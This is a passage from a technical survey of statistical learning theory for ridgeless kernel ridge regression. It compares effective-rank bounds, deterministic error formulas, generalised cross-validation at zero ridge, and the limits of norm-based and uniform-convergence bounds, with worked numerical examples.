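The bias term in the 2019 theorem is much looser than the variance term. In the example with 10,000 small eigenvalues, it is 0.17c at 95 per cent confidence, although the true bias is 0.0001. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020; final version 2023) closed this gap and extended the result to positive λ. The paper's λ is nλ in the notation used here.

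For a suitable k, well below n, their bounds are

variance ≤ C σ² [k/n + n Σ_{j>k} μ_j²/(nλ + T_k)²],

bias ≤ C [Σ_{j>k} θ_j² + (λ + T_k/n)² Σ_{j≤k} θ_j²/μ_j²].

The ridge λ and the tail sum T_k always appear together, so setting λ to zero still leaves T_k in the denominator. The variance bound then becomes a multiple of σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

The bias bound describes what the fit leaves unlearned. In ridge regression with ridge λ + T_k/n, the unlearned fraction of the j-th coefficient is (λ + T_k/n)/(μ_j + λ + T_k/n), which is at most (λ + T_k/n)/μ_j. The fit learns almost nothing about components beyond k, where it stores the noise, so their whole mean square remains as bias.

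The next table lists the two expressions for the example, omitting the unknown constant C, alongside Bach's variance bound for a failure probability of 0.05. Bach's theorem would require far more than 100 samples at the smaller values of λ.

| λ | Bias expression | Variance expression | Bach's variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0121 | 0.0025 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0031 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 335 |
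| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | infinite |

Below about λ = 0.01, the explicit ridge is smaller than the self-induced one, and lowering it further changes little. Lu and colleagues find a similar lower limit on regularisation for inner-product kernels on high-dimensional spheres. They show that the risk equals, up to constant factors, that of a simpler population model whose regularisation is of order max{λ, 1/n}.

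Tsigler and Bartlett drop the assumption of independent components and instead require that the eigenvalues of K_{>k} + nλI agree up to a constant factor. A large λ guarantees this, and a well-spread tail can provide it at λ = 0. They still assume that the components have mean zero and are jointly sub-Gaussian. Their lower bounds match their upper bounds up to constants, though the lower bound on the bias is averaged over random signs of the target's coefficients.

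They also assume that the noise is independent of the inputs. They cite an example by Shamir in which the noise depends on the inputs and the results fail, even though the eigenvalues of the tail matrix agree up to a constant. Any part of the target that the kernel cannot represent is also noise that depends on the inputs.

An illustration in the same paper shows how weighting the features affects the fit. It uses 60 points on the interval from 0 to π, with labels cos(3x) plus noise of standard deviation 0.4. A fit with 2,000 equally weighted cosines passes through every label but is close to zero between the points. When the m-th cosine has weight 1/m, the fit still passes through every label, but it follows cos(3x) and uses high frequencies to fit the noise.

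The weighted fit is not benign in the strict sense, although Tsigler and Bartlett label it benign. The eigenvalues fall like 1/m², so r_k is only about k and is never a large multiple of n for k below n. The fit nearly joins neighbouring points with straight lines. At a fraction t of the way between two points, its noise variance is σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages two-thirds of σ² however many points there are.

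### Why common kernels break the assumptions

Theorems about independent components do not carry over directly to kernels, because every component of a kernel is a function of the same input. On an interval, for example, the value of cos(x) determines cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1 and all the other cosines. For kernels on a sphere that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, the first component is generally a constant, whose mean is not zero.

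Many kernels also violate the sub-Gaussian condition, because no single constant works for all their components. Barzilai and Shamir consider the Gaussian kernel exp(−3(x − x′)²/8) with standard normal inputs. Its components, which are related to Hermite polynomials, have third and higher moments that grow exponentially with the index. Inner-product kernels on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions have spherical harmonics as their components, and the third moments of these also grow without limit. A proof that treats such components as Gaussian can give a bound below the true error.

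Individual components may spike even when sums over many components stay steady. Barzilai and Shamir therefore put conditions only on the sums. They define α_k as the smallest value, over inputs x, of

Σ_{j>k} μ_j φ_j(x)²/T_k,

and β_k as the largest value over x of this ratio and of two others,

(1/k) Σ_{j≤k} φ_j(x)²  and  Σ_{j>k} μ_j² φ_j(x)²/Σ_{j>k} μ_j².

Each ratio averages one, so α_k is at most one and β_k is at least one. The diagonal entries of K_{>k} lie between α_k T_k and β_k T_k. Both constants equal one in the examples with random signs. They also equal one for inner-product kernels on a sphere when the first k eigenfunctions include all or none of the harmonics of each degree, because the squares of all harmonics of one degree add up to a constant.

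Barzilai and Shamir's eigenvalue theorem assumes that β_k T_k goes to zero along some sequence of k. Their own Gaussian example violates this assumption, although they write that they know of no interesting kernel to which their analysis does not apply. With normally distributed inputs, each component φ_j(x) goes to zero as x moves away from the origin, while K(x, x) stays at one. Far from the origin, the components after the first k therefore account for almost all of K(x, x), so β_k T_k is at least one for every k. The theory works best for inputs on a sphere or another bounded domain.

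### A positive lower bound for every eigenvalue

The relative bounds of Barzilai and Shamir improve on the additive estimates discussed earlier. Up to absolute constants, the k-th eigenvalue of K/n is at most

β_k [(1 + k log(k)/n) μ_k + log(k+1) T_k/n],

and at least

μ_k (counted only if β_k k log k is small enough compared with n) + α_k (1 − n/(δ√R_m)) T_m/n,

for any m ≥ k, where δ is part of the allowed failure probability. The first term of the lower bound covers roughly the top n/log n eigenvalues. The second covers all n of them, provided that some m makes R_m larger than n²/δ².

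The requirement on R_m comes from the simplest way to control the off-diagonal entries. Their squares add up to about n² Σ_{j>m} μ_j², and no eigenvalue of the off-diagonal part can exceed the square root of this sum, which is nT_m/√R_m. This argument needs no independence, but it requires many more directions because it does not account for cancellation. In the example with 100 samples and 95 per cent confidence, R_m would have to exceed four million, whereas 10,000 small eigenvalues were more than enough with independent signs.

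For slowly decaying eigenvalues the result is strong. Barzilai and Shamir take μ_k proportional to 1/(k log^(1+a) k), with a > 0, and set m = n². The smallest eigenvalue of K/n is then at least of order 1/(n log^a n), larger than μ_n by a factor of about log n. The classical view that the n-th eigenvalue of K/n should be close to μ_n is therefore wrong here. (The printed theorem limits m to n, but this example needs the larger value.)

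For μ_k = 1/k² and 1000 samples, the additive estimate gave a positive lower bound for only four eigenvalues. If all unknown constants were one, the first term of the new bound would give a positive lower bound for about 190, and the second would put all 1000 above about 10⁻¹² with 95 per cent confidence. That is positive, as a bound at λ = 0 requires, but it is a million times smaller than μ_1000, so this argument can guarantee only a very weak self-induced ridge.

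### A risk bound for any ridge

How close the tail matrix is to a multiple of the identity also enters their bound on the excess risk. They measure it by

ρ = (μ_{k+1} + s_max + λ)/(s_min + λ),

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K_{>k}/n. A small ρ means that the tail acts evenly, like a ridge. If β_k k log k is below a constant times n, then with probability at least 1 − δ, minus a term that is exponentially small in n/(β_k² k),

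variance ≤ C ρ² σ² [k/n + min(Σ_{j>k} μ_j²/(n μ_{k+1}²), n/(α_k² R_k))],

bias ≤ C ρ³ [(1/δ) Σ_{j>k} θ_j² + (λ + β_k T_k/n)² Σ_{j≤k} θ_j²/μ_j²].

The bound holds for any λ ≥ 0, any noise level and any input dimension, and it is finite at zero ridge whenever s_min is positive. The user can choose k, and the eigenvalues need not be in order, which helps with convolutional network kernels, whose eigenvalues are difficult to sort. If ρ is bounded and the earlier assumptions hold, the bound reproduces those of Tsigler and Bartlett.

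In the example with 10,000 small eigenvalues, ρ is about 1.5, which makes the bound looser by factors of 2.3 and 3.4, on top of the constants. When eigenvalues decay faster, ρ can be large. For eigenvalues that fall like k^(−1−a), the guaranteed ρ grows like n^a and the ridgeless variance bound grows like n^(2a), up to logarithmic factors. An explicit ridge lowers ρ towards one, so a small λ can improve the guarantee much more than it improves the fit.

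The bound also loosens as the required confidence rises. Its factor of 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability, multiplies the unlearned part of the target by 20 at 95 per cent confidence and by 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. Sub-Gaussian assumptions allow much smaller failure probabilities with little increase in the bound. Barzilai and Shamir give no general lower bound to match their upper bound, and they name this as an open problem, especially for fast-decaying eigenvalues, where it is unclear whether ρ grows because the error does or only because of the method of proof.

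### Results from 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 study interpolating fits that minimise other norms of the coefficients, and both include the squared norm as a special case. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, consider a few features that carry the signal and m further features with a common variance v. For the squared norm, overfitting is benign if the signal features have an effective rank far below n and

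m v ≪ n ≪ m.

The left inequality keeps the self-induced ridge mv/n small, and the right one ensures that the noise is spread over enough directions. Bartlett and colleagues had already found the same criteria. The 2026 theorem also assumes independent sub-Gaussian features, so for the squared norm it confirms the earlier conditions but does not extend them to common kernels.

Its numerical guarantee is also weaker. For 100 samples and 10,000 small eigenvalues, the main expression is about 1.2 at 95 per cent confidence, even before its constant is included, while the true error is 0.005.

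Earlier work proved that interpolation with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients can be benign for Gaussian features. Barzilai and Shamir show that when the features are scaled random signs and the noise is suitable, this method's excess risk instead grows at least like σ² log n with constant probability. Under their assumptions, minimising the squared norm is not sensitive to the feature distribution in this way, which is some reassurance about squared-norm results that rely on Gaussian calculations.

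Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, allow features that satisfy only mild moment conditions, among other cases. For the squared norm they restate the necessary and sufficient conditions from earlier work as four quantities that must all go to zero. With k = k* and ‖f_k‖ for the RKHS norm of the target's first k components, these are

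σ√(k/n),  σ√(n/R_k),  ‖f_k‖√(T_k/n)  and  √(Σ_{j>k} θ_j²).

In the example, the four terms equal 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0. Their squares are on the scale of the excess risk. The first two squares add up to the correct variance, 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005. The third square is 0.01, although the bias is only 0.0001, because it contains the self-induced ridge where Tsigler and Bartlett's bound contains the square of that ridge.

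## Can a formula proved for positive ridge be carried to zero?

The effective-rank bounds determine the ridgeless error only up to unknown constants. A deterministic equivalent is a non-random formula, free of such constants, that approximates the excess risk of the fit to a single random sample using only n, λ, σ², the kernel eigenvalues and the target's coefficients. The formula is finite at λ = 0 unless p = n. But most proofs of its accuracy assume a positive ridge, and their error estimates grow without limit as the ridge goes to zero, so the ridgeless case needs a separate proof.

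### The effective ridge

On a finite sample, ridge regression shrinks the target more than λ alone would suggest. The effective ridge κ is the ridge that would produce the same shrinkage if the sample represented the input distribution perfectly. Component k keeps the fraction μ_k/(μ_k + κ) of its coefficient, and these fractions sum to the effective dimension N(κ).

The value of κ follows from the effective dimension of the fit on the sample. This equals n − nλ tr(K + nλI)⁻¹, where tr is the trace, and by the definition of κ it should be close to N(κ). The i-th diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/(nλ + q_i), where q_i is the part of K(x_i, x_i) that ridge regression on the other training inputs leaves unexplained. It leaves the fraction κ/(μ_k + κ) of component k, so q_i averages about κN(κ). If every q_i is close to this average, the trace is n/(nλ + κN(κ)), and the two expressions for the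 effective dimension agree only if

λ = κ (1 − (1/n) Σ_k μ_k/(μ_k + κ)).

The proofs therefore need assumptions that keep the q_i close to their average, and strongly dependent features can violate these assumptions. The equation also implies that the trace equals 1/κ, so κ can be estimated from the kernel matrix.

For positive λ the bracket must be positive, so N(κ) must be below n. As κ rises from zero, N(κ) falls steadily from p towards zero. If p is at most n, every positive κ satisfies the condition, and κ goes to zero with λ. If p is above n, κ stays above the value at which N(κ) = n and converges to it as λ goes to zero.

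In the example with 100 samples, one large eigenvalue and 10,000 small ones, this gives κ = 0.01 at zero ridge, the same as the self-induced ridge T_1/n. With 200 small eigenvalues with the same sum, T_1/n is still 0.01 but κ is 0.0051.

### From the effective ridge to the error

Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, explain the error formulas through a simpler problem with the same excess risk. In it, one observes each coefficient θ_k directly, with noise of variance ω²/n, and multiplies the observation by μ_k/(μ_k + κ). The noise level is ω² = σ² + R, where R is the excess risk itself, because errors in the other coefficients act as additional noise. With

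η = (1/n) Σ_k μ_k²/(μ_k + κ)²,

the excess risk must satisfy

R = κ² Σ_k θ_k²/(μ_k + κ)² + η(σ² + R).

Solving for R and separating out the part proportional to σ² gives

bias = κ² Σ_k θ_k²/(μ_k + κ)² / (1 − η),  variance = σ² η/(1 − η).

If all p eigenvalues equal one and p is greater than n, then κ = p/n − 1 and η = n/p at zero ridge, and both formulas reduce to those of Hastie and colleagues. In the example with 200 small eigenvalues, η is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, which matches the true variance, whereas the effective-rank expression gave 0.13.

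When p is above n and λ = 0, the fractions μ_k/(μ_k + κ) sum to exactly n, so η is the sum of their squares divided by their sum. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) uses this ratio to explain the size of the variance. If nearly every fraction is close to zero or one, η is close to one and the variance is very large. If the fit instead consists of small fractions of many components, η is small and interpolation does little harm.

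### Eigenvalues that follow a power law

Suppose μ_k = k^(−a) with a above 1. For small κ, an integral approximates the effective dimension:

N(κ) ≈ ∫ dx/(1 + κx^a) = C κ^(−1/a), with C = (π/a)/sin(π/a),

where x runs from zero to infinity. At zero ridge N(κ) = n, so κ ≈ (C/n)^a, a fixed multiple of μ_n. The sum in η becomes the same integral with the denominator squared, and integration by parts shows that squaring multiplies it by 1 − 1/a. So η tends to 1 − 1/a, and the ridgeless variance tends to

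σ² (1 − 1/a)/(1/a) = (a − 1)σ².

| a | Limit of η | Limit of κ/μ_n | Limit of the ridgeless variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 12.8 | 0.1σ² |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 3.8 | 0.5σ² |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | σ² |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 2σ² |

This is tempered overfitting, meaning that the error stays bounded but does not go to zero as the number of samples grows. The formula approaches its limit quickly: for a = 2, it gives 0.90σ² at ten samples and 0.99σ² at a hundred.

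A ridge of the same order as μ_n already lowers the variance noticeably. In terms of t = λ/κ, Cheng and Montanari's formula for positive ridge is

variance ≈ σ² (a − 1)(1 − t)/(1 + (a − 1)t).

For a = 2 and a thousand samples, λ = 0.000005 makes t about one half and cuts the variance from σ² to σ²/3.

Power-law eigenvalues can come from the data. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) study Gaussian inputs whose j-th coordinate has variance proportional to j^(−a). For a above 1 and kernels that are polynomials in the inner product of two inputs, they find that the kernel eigenvalues fall with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors. Rizzi and colleagues prove that the error formulas hold for such kernels and data, and find that for a above 1 the ridgeless variance levels off at a constant, as the power-law calculation predicts.

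### Why zero ridge needs its own proof

On any one sample, the true variance and the formula both converge as λ goes to zero, but the proof's bound on the difference between them may not converge.

Large-sample theorems add a problem with the order of limits. Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi (2026), in *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression*, use kernels that measure the similarity of two inputs by the overlap of the quantum states a circuit prepares from them. They prove the error formulas for each fixed λ > 0 as n and p grow in proportion. They then let λ go to zero in the formula at finite n and p, which reproduces the peak at p = n and its growth like 1/√λ. They state that this does not prove the formula when λ shrinks as p grows.

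Their kernels also show why the caution is necessary. K(x, x) is always 1, so the eigenvalues sum to one regardless of their number. Kamisoyama and colleagues show that, at any fixed positive λ, κ therefore tends to λ and η tends to zero as n and p grow, so the variance disappears. For example, with p = 2n equal eigenvalues of 1/p, the variance is 0.004σ² when n = 1000 and λ = 0.01, and it keeps falling as n grows. Taking n to infinity before taking λ to zero therefore gives a limiting variance of zero. This is the wrong order for ridgeless regression, whose variance with normal features is σ²n/(p − n − 1), or about σ² at every large n.

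Kamisoyama and colleagues test the formula well beyond the cases they prove. They simulate circuits with three and five qubits, which give up to 1,024 features, and use ridges as small as 10⁻¹⁰. The formula closely matches the measured errors.

Cheng and Montanari give an error estimate for finite n with explicit dependence on λ. For power-law eigenvalues, their bound on the relative error of the variance formula grows like t^(−12.5)/n, apart from logarithms and a small power of n. The exponent comes from a factor t^(−9.5) and the cube of a factor that grows like 1/t. At t = 0.1, t^(−12.5) is about three trillion.

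### Comparing zero ridge with a small positive one

Cheng and Montanari reach λ = 0 by comparing it with a small positive ridge. Let V(λ) be the true variance on a given sample and V*(λ) the formula. Then

|V(0) − V*(0)| ≤ |V(0) − V(λ)| + |V(λ) − V*(λ)| + |V*(λ) − V*(0)|.

The theorem for positive ridge bounds the middle term. The other two terms are the changes in the true variance and in the formula between λ and zero, and both are small when λ is small enough.

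Each nonzero eigenvalue s of the sample covariance matrix contributes to the true variance in proportion to s/(s + λ)². Removing the ridge therefore multiplies the true variance by at most (1 + λ/s_min)², where s_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The relative change in the formula is at most 8t/(1 − η)², with η evaluated at zero ridge, so the argument weakens near p = n, where η approaches one.

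The proof again needs a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, s_min. If the features are independent, the proof can keep only the first components, up to a fixed multiple of n, and replace their eigenvalues with the smallest among them. For μ_k = 1/k² and n = 1000, keeping 4,000 components gives the best bound. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, s_min is then above roughly μ_4000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸. Barzilai and Shamir's argument, which does not need independence, guaranteed only about 10⁻¹² in the same case.

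A smaller t reduces the change between λ and zero, which is proportional to t, but it increases the approximation error, which grows like t^(−12.5)/n. Choosing t to be about n^(−2/27) balances the two. Cheng and Montanari state a slightly weaker result: for eigenvalues that decay like a power of k, the variance formula at λ = 0 has a relative error of order n^(−1/15). This result proves the limit (a − 1)σ² for features that are independent and sub-Gaussian, or that satisfy a related concentration condition.

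The paper's proof shows only that the change between λ and zero vanishes at a linear rate, not faster than any power of λ, as the paper states in a remark on its method. No faster rate than linear is possible in general. For a = 2, the formula is σ²(1 − t)/(1 + t), which falls by about 2tσ² as t rises from zero.

The theorem gives no useful error bound at realistic sample sizes. For a = 2, it requires t to be at most (1 − η)²/8 = 1/32, so t^(−12.5) is at least about 6 × 10¹⁸. Even if every unknown constant were one, the bound would be vacuous for any existing dataset. Cheng and Montanari do not expect their exponents to be the best possible. In their simulations of ridgeless regression with Gaussian features, which used 20 runs at each sample size, the formulas were far more accurate than the theorems guarantee.

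The bias is harder. When p/n stays bounded and above one, and no eigenvalue is close to zero, they prove relative errors of order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. This improves on Hastie and colleagues, whose additive error terms could exceed the bias when the bias was small. But for power-law eigenvalues, the error their method allows at λ = 0 is larger than their upper bound on the bias, so they have no sharp result for the bias in that case. Their theorems also assume that Σ θ_k²/μ_k² is finite, which is much stricter than requiring the target to lie in the RKHS.

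When p < n, κ goes to zero with λ and the comparison no longer works. Cheng and Montanari use a different proof for this case, which gives a relative error of order n^(−1/5) for the variance if p/n stays away from zero and one.

### Replacing inverse powers of λ with the tail sum

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove a theorem that includes λ = 0 from the start. It also drops the smoothness requirement on the target, which need not lie in the RKHS. They split the kernel after m components, as in the analysis of self-induced regularisation, and make these assumptions:

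- Weighted sums of the first m components have tails that decay at least like exp(−t^c) for some c > 0, and quadratic expressions in them stay close to their averages, up to a factor φ.
- The kernel matrix K_{>m} of the remaining components is close to T_m times the identity.
- The part of the target beyond component m does not take extreme values too often, and the noise is sub-Gaussian.
- The ratio (nλ + T_m)/μ_{m+1} is at least 2n.

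These conditions allow polynomial features, whose tails are too heavy for the sub-Gaussian theory. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to one, the relative error is at most of order

(nλ + T_m)^(−6) [φ/√n + √(nμ_{m+1}/(nλ + T_m))],

apart from logarithms, when nλ + T_m is below one. The inverse power of λ has become an inverse power of nλ + T_m, which stays finite at zero ridge. In the example with 10,000 small eigenvalues, m = 1 gives T_1 = 1, and each of the two terms in the square bracket is about 0.1.

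The bound is therefore small at λ = 0 only if many small eigenvalues together hold a substantial share of the total. A fixed kernel with power-law eigenvalues does not meet this condition. For μ_k = 1/k², m must be larger than n, so T_m is below 1/n and the leading factor is above n⁶. The full theorem is milder than this simplified version. For independent features and μ_k = k^(−a), its error goes to zero at λ = 0 if a is below 3/2, but not if the eigenvalues decay faster. Cheng and Montanari's variance result covers every a above 1.

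The theorem suits problems where the input dimension d grows with n. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and a kernel that depends on their inner product, the high-degree polynomials keep a constant share of the sum of the eigenvalues as d grows. Misiakiewicz and Saeed show that the formula's relative error at λ = 0 is then at most about d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. At d = 24 this bound is 0.45, which is too large to be of much use. But in simulations at that dimension, with zero ridge and up to 20,000 samples, the formula follows the measured error closely through several peaks.

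They also tested it on images of handwritten digits with zero ridge, using two Gaussian kernels and a neural tangent kernel. They estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images, and the predictions matched the average error over 50 runs. Nobody has verified the theorem's assumptions for such data. Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error stays random at every sample size, and no deterministic formula can be accurate for those kernels.

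### Generalised cross-validation at zero ridge

The error formulas depend on the eigenvalues and the target, which are unknown in practice. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), a method from the late 1970s, estimates the error from the training data alone. It divides the mean squared training error by (1 − D/n)², where D is the effective dimension of the fit on the sample. For an interpolating fit, the training error is zero and D equals n, so the estimate is 0/0.

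The limit is well defined, however. The vector of training residuals is nλ(K + nλI)⁻¹y, and 1 − D/n equals λ tr(K + nλI)⁻¹. The numerator and the denominator both contain λ², which cancels:

GCV(λ) = n yᵀ(K + nλI)⁻²y / (tr(K + nλI)⁻¹)².

If K is invertible, setting λ = 0 gives

GCV(0) = n yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)².

Leave-one-out cross-validation explains why an interpolating fit still contains information about its error. If we remove training point i and refit without a ridge, the error in predicting y_i is the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹. GCV replaces each diagonal entry with the average of them all, so it works best when they are nearly equal. The effective ridge equation needs the same condition on the q_i.

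In the example with 10,000 small eigenvalues, tr K⁻¹ is about 100 and yᵀK⁻²y is typically about 25.5, so GCV(0) is about 0.255. The true squared error in predicting a new noisy label is also 0.255, the sum of the noise variance (0.25) and the excess risk (0.005).

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that the ratio of GCV to this total error is close to one simultaneously for all λ between zero and a chosen maximum. They make the same assumptions as for the error formula, and the bound has the same form with λ set to zero, so it contains T_m^(−6). Their result therefore shows that GCV is accurate at zero ridge when many small eigenvalues of similar size make up a substantial share of the sum of all eigenvalues. In that case, choosing the λ with the lowest GCV, which may be zero, also gives a total error close to the best available.

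The guarantee concerns the total error, and the excess risk may be a small part of that. With Gaussian noise, the average of 100 squared noise values varies by about 14 per cent from sample to sample, so GCV(0) in the example varies by about 0.035. This is seven times the excess risk, so subtracting σ² from GCV(0) would not show how well the interpolating fit has recovered the target.

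## Can bounds based on norms or stability be repaired at zero ridge?

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, gave evidence that replacing the estimate Y/√λ with the actual norm of the fit, which stays finite at λ = 0, is not enough to repair the norm-based bounds. In their experiments, kernel fits to noisy labels often predicted well, even though the norm needed to fit noise with a smooth kernel can be enormous.

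### The norm it takes to fit noise

They used Gaussian and Laplace kernels on six real datasets (three of images, two of speech and one of newsgroup posts) and two artificial datasets with 50 input dimensions. They compared interpolating fits with fits from gradient descent stopped early, which acts much like a ridge. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the interpolating Gaussian fit misclassified 1.24 per cent of test images, and the best early-stopped fit 1.21 per cent. Stopping early helped more on the newsgroup posts, where the error fell from 38.8 to 36.2 per cent.

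Belkin and colleagues then replaced some of the labels with random ones. With 10 per cent random labels and 15,000 digits, the interpolating fits had errors of 12.2 per cent (Gaussian) and 11.4 per cent (Laplace), of which at least 9 per cent was unavoidable because of the noise. Even with 80 per cent random labels, the fits did much better than chance. A useful bound for that case would have to lie between 72 per cent, the unavoidable error, and 90 per cent, the error of random guessing.

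These are classification errors, which can be near their minimum even when the excess risk is not small. For example, a prediction of 0.3 where the true function is 0.8 still has the correct sign.

Their theorem concerns Gaussian kernels on a bounded domain in d dimensions, with labels of +1 or −1 that the inputs do not fully determine. With high probability, any function that fits all the labels, by at least a fixed margin on a fixed share of them, has norm above

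A exp(B n^(1/d))

for some positive constants A and B. The proof compares two estimates of the capacity of a ball in the RKHS. A ball that contains a fit to n noisy labels must have capacity of order n, because the fit has no training error but cannot avoid test error. The capacity of a ball of radius ρ in a Gaussian RKHS grows only like (log ρ)^d, so log ρ must be at least of order n^(1/d).

Many bounds on the gap between training and test error have the form C₁ + C₂‖f‖^a/n^b with fixed powers a and b. When a Gaussian kernel fit interpolates noisy labels, every such bound with a > 0 goes to infinity as n grows. Some bounds depend on the norm only through its logarithm, but Belkin and colleagues found that these include a nonzero accuracy parameter and so do not cover exact interpolation.

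The theorem is weak in high dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and n^(1/784) rises only from 1.009 to 1.014 as n goes from 1,000 to 60,000. The measured norms are better evidence there. Adding 1 per cent label noise to MNIST raised them significantly.

A short calculation shows that the difficulty also affects kernels that are not smooth. The squared norm of the ridgeless fit is yᵀK⁻¹y, and its average over the noise is at least σ² tr K⁻¹. The average of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues is at least the reciprocal of their average, so tr K⁻¹ ≥ n²/tr K. If K(x, x) = R² at every input, this gives

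average of ‖f̂‖²R²/n ≥ σ².

The complexity BR/√n of a ball that contains the fit therefore stays at about σ or more, however large n is. In the example with 100 samples, one large eigenvalue and 10,000 small ones, the squared norm is about 26 for the fit and 1 for the target. The standard bound for a ball whose radius equals the norm of the fit, 4(Y + BR)BR/√n, is about 25. The fit's total error, including the noise in the new label, is 0.255, and predicting zero has an error of 1.25.

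### Bounds computed from the fitted function alone

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, prove that no refinement can work if it is an upper bound on the excess risk that depends only on the fitted function, n and the allowed failure probability δ, and is valid for every sub-Gaussian distribution of a fixed scale. The only other condition is that, for the same fitted function, increasing n by up to a factor of two multiplies the bound by at most a constant. This condition is mild, since any bound that decreases with n satisfies it.

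For every such bound there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the ridgeless excess risk is at most a constant times 1/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Yet for most n, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least one half.

The proof builds two problems that produce the same fitted functions. Both start from Gaussian inputs in about n² dimensions and label noise of variance 1/81. The input covariance has one eigenvalue of 1/81 and many tiny, equal ones.

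In one problem, Bartlett and Long draw a fixed multiple of n inputs and make these the only inputs that can occur, so training samples contain repeats. If there are n possible inputs and n draws, about 37 per cent of the inputs appear exactly once, and at each of these the fit reproduces a single noisy label. These inputs alone contribute about 0.37σ² to the excess risk, so the fit cannot be benign.

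In the other problem, every input is new and interpolation is benign. Each label is the average of a random number of noisy labels, with the distribution of that number chosen to match the repeats. Merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels does not change the ridgeless fit. After merging, samples from the first problem have exactly the same distribution as samples of random size from the second. A bound that uses only the fitted function and the sample size must be large for the first problem, so it must often be large for the second. The mild condition deals with the change in sample size caused by merging. (One step of the proof uses a noise variance of 1/2 instead of 1/81, which affects only a constant.)

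The training error would distinguish the two problems. It is zero in the benign problem. In the other, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so with n draws from n possible inputs the ridgeless fit has a training error of about 0.37σ².

### Bounds for every function of the same norm

Uniform convergence means bounding the gap between training and test error for all functions in a set at once. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) test this method on a problem where the ridgeless fit is consistent, meaning that its excess risk goes to zero as n grows. A few Gaussian features of variance one determine the target. The others, called junk features, have small equal variances that sum to T. They let the number of junk features go to infinity for each n, which makes the self-induced ridge exactly T/n. If T/n goes to zero, the fit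 is consistent.

Even so, the largest gap between training and test error over functions with norm at most ‖f̂‖ goes to infinity on average. The squared norm of the fit grows like σ²n/T. The largest error in the sample covariance shrinks only like √(T/n), and one of these functions can lie along the direction where that error occurs. The gap therefore grows at least like σ²√(n/T). In the running example, which has the same structure, the covariance error is about 0.1 and the available squared length is about 17, so some function within the norm limit has a gap of roughly 1.7.

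Considering a smaller set of predictors does not help if the bound covers gaps between training and test error in both directions. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro consider only the fits that the method produces on typical samples, and reverse the sign of every junk feature in a sample. The new sample is as likely as the old one, and the fit to it has a test error close to σ². If the labels are pure noise, this fit predicts −y_i at the original input x_i, so its squared error on the original sample averages 4σ². The gap is 3σ², but proving consistency requires a bound of σ². The paper proves the same result when there are signal features, and for many other interpolation methods.

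The function in this argument has a high training error and a low test error, which would be harmless in practice. The argument therefore does not rule out a bound that only limits how far the test error exceeds the training error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro expect such a one-sided bound to diverge too for the norm ball, but they do not prove it.

### Restricting the set to interpolating functions

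The same paper avoids this problem by comparing only functions with zero training error. In the junk-feature problem, the largest total error among interpolating functions with norm at most a times the smallest possible norm tends to a²σ² on average. Setting a = 1 proves that the ridgeless fit is consistent. An interpolating function whose norm is 10 per cent above the minimum has a total error of at most about 1.21σ².

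The result comes from the functions one can add to the ridgeless fit f̂ without changing its training predictions. Any such function is zero at every training input, so it is orthogonal to f̂ in the RKHS. Let q be the largest mean square, on new inputs, of a function of norm one that is zero at all training inputs. Allowing norm B instead of ‖f̂‖ raises the largest total error by about q(B² − ‖f̂‖²), plus a cross term. In the example, q is about 0.01, so allowing 10 per cent more norm raises the largest error from 0.255 to about 0.31 without the cross term, or at most 0.34 with it.

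Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the idea to any Gaussian features. In the notation used here, choose k well below n and any B ≥ ‖f*‖. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating function with norm at most B satisfies

total error ≤ (1 + γ) B²T_k/n,

where T_k is again the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th and

γ = C(√(log(1/δ)/r_k) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)), with C at most 66.

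The theorem requires γ ≤ 1. The bound does not contain λ or require a lower bound on the eigenvalues of K. The factor in front of B²T_k/n tends to one, which is essential because B²T_k/n is close to σ². A constant factor of two would leave a bound of about σ² on the excess risk even in the limit.

To obtain a bound without a measured norm, Koehler and colleagues show that the ridgeless fit has norm at most about ‖f*‖ + σ√(n/T_k) when the effective ranks are large. Putting this in place of B gives

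total error ≤ (1 + γ)(1 + ε)(σ + ‖f*‖√(T_k/n))²,

where ε goes to zero if r_k and n are large and n/R_k is small. This recovers the conditions for benign overfitting found by Bartlett, Long and colleagues. As a guide to the size of the error it is weaker. For the example it gives a total error of (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36 even with γ = ε = 0, so its bound on the excess risk is 0.11. The true value is 0.005. The measured norm gives a total error of about 0.26, which is much closer.

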